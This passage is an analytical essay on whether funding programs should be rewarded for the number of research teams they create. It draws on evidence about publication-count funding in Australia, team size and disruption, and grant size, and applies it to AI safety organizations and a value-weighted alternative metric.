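The program doesn't pay for the teams it adds. Every independent organization needs someone to raise money, run the payroll and file the accounts, whether it employs three researchers or thirty. Suppose this work costs each team $300,000 a year, and donors have $3 million for the whole cohort.

| Teams | Fixed costs | Left for research | Research money per team |
|---|---|---|---|
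| 1 | $0.3 million | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |
| 3 | $0.9 million | $2.1 million | $700,000 |
| 5 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| 8 | $2.4 million | $0.6 million | $75,000 |
| 10 | $3.0 million | nothing | nothing |

Going from three teams to eight would earn the program another $250,000 and take $1.5 million out of research. With $75,000 each, most of the eight teams could not afford one experienced researcher.

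A single team leaves the most money for research, but that doesn't make it the best choice, because several teams can try different approaches and a large budget may bring diminishing returns. If the value of a team's work grows in proportion to its research money raised to the power b, the total value of n teams is proportional to

n × ((3 − 0.3n)/n)ᵇ,

which is highest when n = 10(1 − b). Three teams are best if b is 0.7, and five if it is 0.5. Eight are best only if b is 0.2, which would mean that doubling a team's research money raised its output by just 15%.

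The $300,000 fixed cost is an assumption, and teams can reduce it by sharing an office and an accountant. A new research agenda also doesn't always need a new organization, which is the expensive part. If the eight teams worked inside existing organizations at a fixed cost of $50,000 each, they would together have $2.6 million for research, more than the three independent teams.

### Australia paid its universities by the paper

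The nearest precedent comes from Australian universities. They began reporting their publications to the government in 1993, and in 1995 the number of publications became part of the formula for their research funding. *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (Butler, 2004) points out that a paper in *Nature* earned a university no more than a paper in an obscure journal. A publication was worth A$761 in 1996 and A$1,089 in 2000. Many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it, according to Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*.

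Butler divided scientific journals into four groups by how often researchers cited their papers. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, Australian universities' share of the world's papers rose by 28% in the most-cited group, 15% in the second and 55% in the third, and it doubled in the least-cited group. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. Butler found no similar change in the output of hospitals, government agencies or the national research organization CSIRO, none of which had such a formula. This comparison is her best evidence, because a general trend in Australian science would probably have affected them too.

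She had made a stronger claim in 2003, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*. Australia's share of the world's papers had grown by 25% in a decade, but the impact of its papers had declined. Australia had fallen from sixth to tenth in a ranking of 11 developed countries by citation impact. But it dropped those places between 1988 and 1993, before publications entered the formula.

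Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, used longer time series and concluded that both the quantity and the quality of Australian research had increased. They wrote that if this kind of funding affects quality at all, the effect is positive. Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, recounts Butler's reply that universities had known about the policy and started responding before it took effect. Butler added that Australians had also published more in high-impact journals, but that the increase was smaller than in other journals.

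The two sides can agree that if a country publishes 28% more papers in the best journals and twice as many in the weakest, it has more good papers but a lower average. But van den Besselaar and colleagues found that the average impact of a paper had also risen, so a disagreement remains. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, tried to reconcile the two sides and thought that Butler's critics had somewhat overstated her claims. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, found support for both sides in data on Russian regions. Regions that published more papers per researcher tended to have more citations per paper but a smaller share of papers in top journals. These are correlations, so they don't show what effect a funding formula would have.

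Norway later tried a formula that paid more for papers in better outlets. *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016) compared the two countries. According to the review *Science of science* (2022), it found neither a fall in impact nor a shift toward weaker journals in Norway. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) argues that the 2016 paper's conclusions contradict its own evidence.

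Purnell's study of Indonesia is a cleaner example of people choosing the easiest thing that counts. Official guidelines from 2012 and 2014 encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed sources, but did not distinguish journal articles from conference papers, which are usually quicker to publish. Indonesia's share of conference papers then rose far above that of any other Southeast Asian country, and it hosted more of the conferences. Purnell thought the promotion rules were the most likely explanation.

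There is decent evidence that researchers produce more of whatever earns them money or promotion, but much weaker evidence that average quality falls as a result. The comparison between papers and founded teams is also imperfect. A weak paper mostly takes up its author's time, whereas a weak team in the example above costs $300,000 before it does any research. But a program can't create a lasting team on its own, because somebody has to fund it. This should keep out many weak teams if the funder judges each one itself rather than just trusting the program.

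### Do small teams have better ideas?

More small groups might be welcome if small groups did better research. The best-known evidence for this comes from Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, who studied 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Their study appeared in *Nature* in 2019, after an earlier version called *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017). They found that small teams more often introduce ideas that change a field's direction. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), which summarizes their work, defines a small team as three people or fewer. Small teams tend to build on older, less popular ideas, and large teams often develop what small teams discover. The three researchers wanted science policy to support a mix of team sizes.

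They measured this with the disruption index, which is

(F − B)/(F + B + R).

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. The idea is that if people cite a paper without citing what it built on, it has replaced the earlier work. With 60 papers in F, 20 in B and 120 in R, the index is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 120), or 0.2.

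Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the small-team advantage comes mostly from the length of reference lists. Suppose the paper in this example had listed ten more references, that 20 of the 60 papers in F also cite one of the ten, and that R grows to 300. F and B are then both 40, and the index drops to zero, although the discovery is the same. Larger teams cite more references, which lowers their index. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size.

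Earlier critics had also reported a positive effect of team size after adjusting for references and citations. Wu and two colleagues answered them in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). They reproduced the critics' result using citations from the first five years, but found that larger teams were less disruptive over periods of ten years or more. They attributed the difference to small teams' work taking longer to catch on. That doesn't explain Huang and Xie's reversal, which holds for every period they tried, from two years to 30.

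Huang and Xie then proposed a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it separates prizewinning papers from ordinary ones much better than the old index does. However, a paper cited far more often than its references will usually score well. Prizewinning papers and large teams' papers both attract many citations, so the index may partly measure popularity.

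Both sides count each paper's authors, but the number of authors is a poor guide to the size of an organization. An organization as small as Timaeus could publish one paper with two authors and another with fifteen by working with outsiders. Even if Wu and his co-authors are right, a large organization could get the benefit of small teams by letting two or three people work on their own.

### Small grants and small groups

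Evidence on grant size is more relevant to funders. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) compared the grants and publications of 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. Researchers with larger grants had more impact, but funding explained at most 28% of the differences in impact.

Fortin and Currie found that a researcher with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to get 58% more citations than the best paper of a researcher with an average grant. But that paper would get 14% fewer citations than the best paper from two researchers who each had an average grant. The two smaller grants also produced 20% more papers that were highly cited. Researchers whose funding later increased did not become more productive on average. Fortin and Currie concluded that funders should support many researchers with small grants.

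The grants Fortin and Currie studied paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, while the universities already employed the professors and ran the buildings. Fortin and Currie therefore measured what extra research money achieves when someone else has covered most of the fixed costs. This makes their result a weaker argument for founding more teams than it seems.

Their results suggest values of b for the $3 million cohort. For the number of papers, b was 0.39 in ecology, which would make six teams the best choice, and 0.84 in chemistry, which would make it two. For total citations, b ranged from 0.73 to 1.14, which favors one to three teams. The figure of 20% more highly cited papers implies that b is about 0.74, which also favors three teams. Fortin and Currie's direct estimates for highly cited papers were lower, at 0.22 to 0.43, and would justify six to eight teams, but they are hard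 to reconcile with the 20% figure. So the evidence that favors small grants to professors mostly favors a few independent teams over eight when each team has to cover its own costs.

Studies of research groups are less conclusive. The review in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that groups seem to need about five to eight members to reach a critical mass, but it finds no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. One study of Norwegian microbiologists found no link between group size and productivity.

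There is also an argument for concentration that these figures may not reflect. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that some science depends on expensive shared equipment, such as telescopes and supercomputers. For many AI safety teams, the equivalent is computing power. A team with $75,000 for research can study small models or work on theory, but it can't afford many experiments on large models.

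### Is AI safety splitting into small groups?

Many AI safety organizations are very small. In McAleese's 2025 list of technical organizations, which includes university groups and a few people working alone, the median active organization had five staff. Excluding a duplicate entry for Apart Research, 26 of the 66 active organizations had fewer than five. Newer organizations were more likely to be small.

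| Founded | Active organizations | Fewer than five staff | Median staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 36 | 9 (25%) | 6.5 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 30 | 17 (57%) | 3.5 |

We would expect this whether or not programs were pushing people to found tiny groups, because newer organizations have had less time to grow and some small ones from earlier years may have closed without being recorded. The list includes only three closures, none of them a recent startup from a training program: the Future of Humanity Institute, the technical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a group at New York University. Mergers are just as hard to track. Coordinal Research came from one, but nobody seems to record them systematically.

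The steady share of founders among MATS alumni is slightly reassuring. If MATS had been steering people toward founding to improve its statistics, that share would probably have risen, although rounding could hide a small increase.

No study shows that count-based targets have multiplied small groups in AI safety. There is no public sign that a funder pays programs for each new team, so the conditions for this harm may not exist yet. A funder that starts rewarding counts could test for the harm by repeating Butler's comparison, tracking the programs it rewards and similar programs it doesn't. It would record each new team's size after a year, how much of its budget goes to research, and whether it later closes or merges.

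Meanwhile the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is making much bigger grants. Its $160 million grant for Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads, is its largest ever for AI safety. It made most of its grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks in 2026. It also recently committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and it encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. The Resolution grant could have paid for 320 junior teams for a year at $500,000 each, almost five times as many as McAleese found. Nobody could have found 320 good ones, but the comparison shows that Coefficient Giving is far from spreading its money thinly, and it would lose far more by misjudging Resolution than by misjudging one small team.

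Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders, through a call for new AI safety initiatives named Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving described as still open in autumn 2026. It offers three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Grant | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed, to test an idea and build a team | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months |
| Seed, to launch an organization | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months |
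| Scale, for exceptional founders or organizations with a strong record | $20 million to over $200 million | Not stated |

The smallest of these would not cover a year of fixed costs in the earlier example, but anyone who reaches the second stage should have plenty left for research. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* also discourages needless splitting. It strongly recommends that applicants first talk to people who may already be working on the problem, and invites them to propose a new team at an existing organization if that makes more sense.

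Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* page advertises a bounty for successful founder referrals, which resembles a reward per team. The bounty gives people a reason to talk a friend into founding an organization when the friend would do better in a job. But referrers can't lower the standard for funding, because Coefficient Giving still chooses the founders. This makes the bounty less risky than paying a program for every team it registers.

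Steering people toward founding organizations might be right. Coefficient Giving thinks that many people, especially staff at leading AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. Some of its grantmakers mentor MATS fellows, who may help it set up new organizations, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. A person with some incubator experience was more skeptical, commenting on the post by Muehlhauser (lukeprog) that founding one organization yourself usually achieves more than getting others to found a couple. The commenter's reasons were that a vision is hard to pass on and that people talented enough to carry it out are often already doing something just as good.

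### Counting value instead of teams

A program could reduce the incentive to split teams by reporting a value-weighted count, in which each team adds its estimated value instead of one. In an invented example with five teams, the funder gives each team a panel score at the start, a score for uptake after two years, and a retrospective grade. On all three scales, 1 means a solid team, and an exceptional one can score much higher. The panel score counts for 20%, uptake for 30% and the grade for 50%, because the later scores rest on actual results. The funder then subtracts a percentage for work that others would have done anyway.

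| Team | Panel score | Uptake | Retrospective grade | Overlap discount | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 10% | 3.6 |
| Birch | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Cedar | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0% | 0.8 |
| Elm | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Hazel | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | | 5.5 |

Ash's value, for example, is (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 5) × 0.9 = 3.6, or about two-thirds of the total. The panel liked Birch best, but another group would have done half of its work. Cedar found that a promising method fails, which was useful to know even though nobody will build on it.

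Suppose Ash, which has a budget of $1.5 million, splits in two. The second set of fixed costs reduces its research money from $1.2 million to $0.9 million, and its output also falls by a quarter. The two halves start to repeat each other's work, so their overlap discount rises to 20%. Each half is then worth 4 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the cohort's value-weighted count falls by 22%, from 5.5 to 4.3, while the plain count rises by 20%. If the split had let the halves try two quite different methods, the value might have risen instead, and the value-weighted count could have reflected that.

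A program could still game this measure. The two halves of Ash might put both names on every result and each claim full credit. If the funder didn't notice, each half would be worth 3.6 and the cohort's total would rise to 9.1. To prevent this, the funder has to count each result once and divide the credit.

The separate scores are also open to manipulation. Birch could describe its agenda in unusual terms to reduce its overlap discount from 50% to 10%, which would raise its value from 0.6 to about 1.1. Elm and Hazel could adopt each other's tools. If that raised both their uptake scores to 1.5, it would add 0.7 to the total without helping anyone else. But the program would gain most by arguing about Ash's retrospective grade. Lowering that grade from 5 to 3 would reduce the cohort's total by 0.9, which is more than the individual value of Birch, Cedar, Elm or Hazel.

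The measure still rewards low standards, because even a team like Hazel adds 0.1 points. To remove that reward, a funder could subtract what the money would have achieved elsewhere. If its other grants produce 0.4 points per million dollars, and each of the five original teams costs $1.5 million, each team must be worth 0.6 points to break even. The cohort's score is then 5.5 − 3.0 = 2.5, and a second Hazel would lower it by 0.5. The program would then have a reason to argue that the funder's other grants achieve less than 0.4 points per million dollars.

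Dividing the total by the cost creates the opposite problem. The five teams produce 0.73 points per million dollars, and Ash alone would have produced 2.4. A program judged on that ratio would have a reason to drop Cedar, even though Cedar is worth more than it costs. Because the program couldn't know in advance which team would do as well as Ash, it would probably accept only a few founders with impressive records and turn away the unusual ones.
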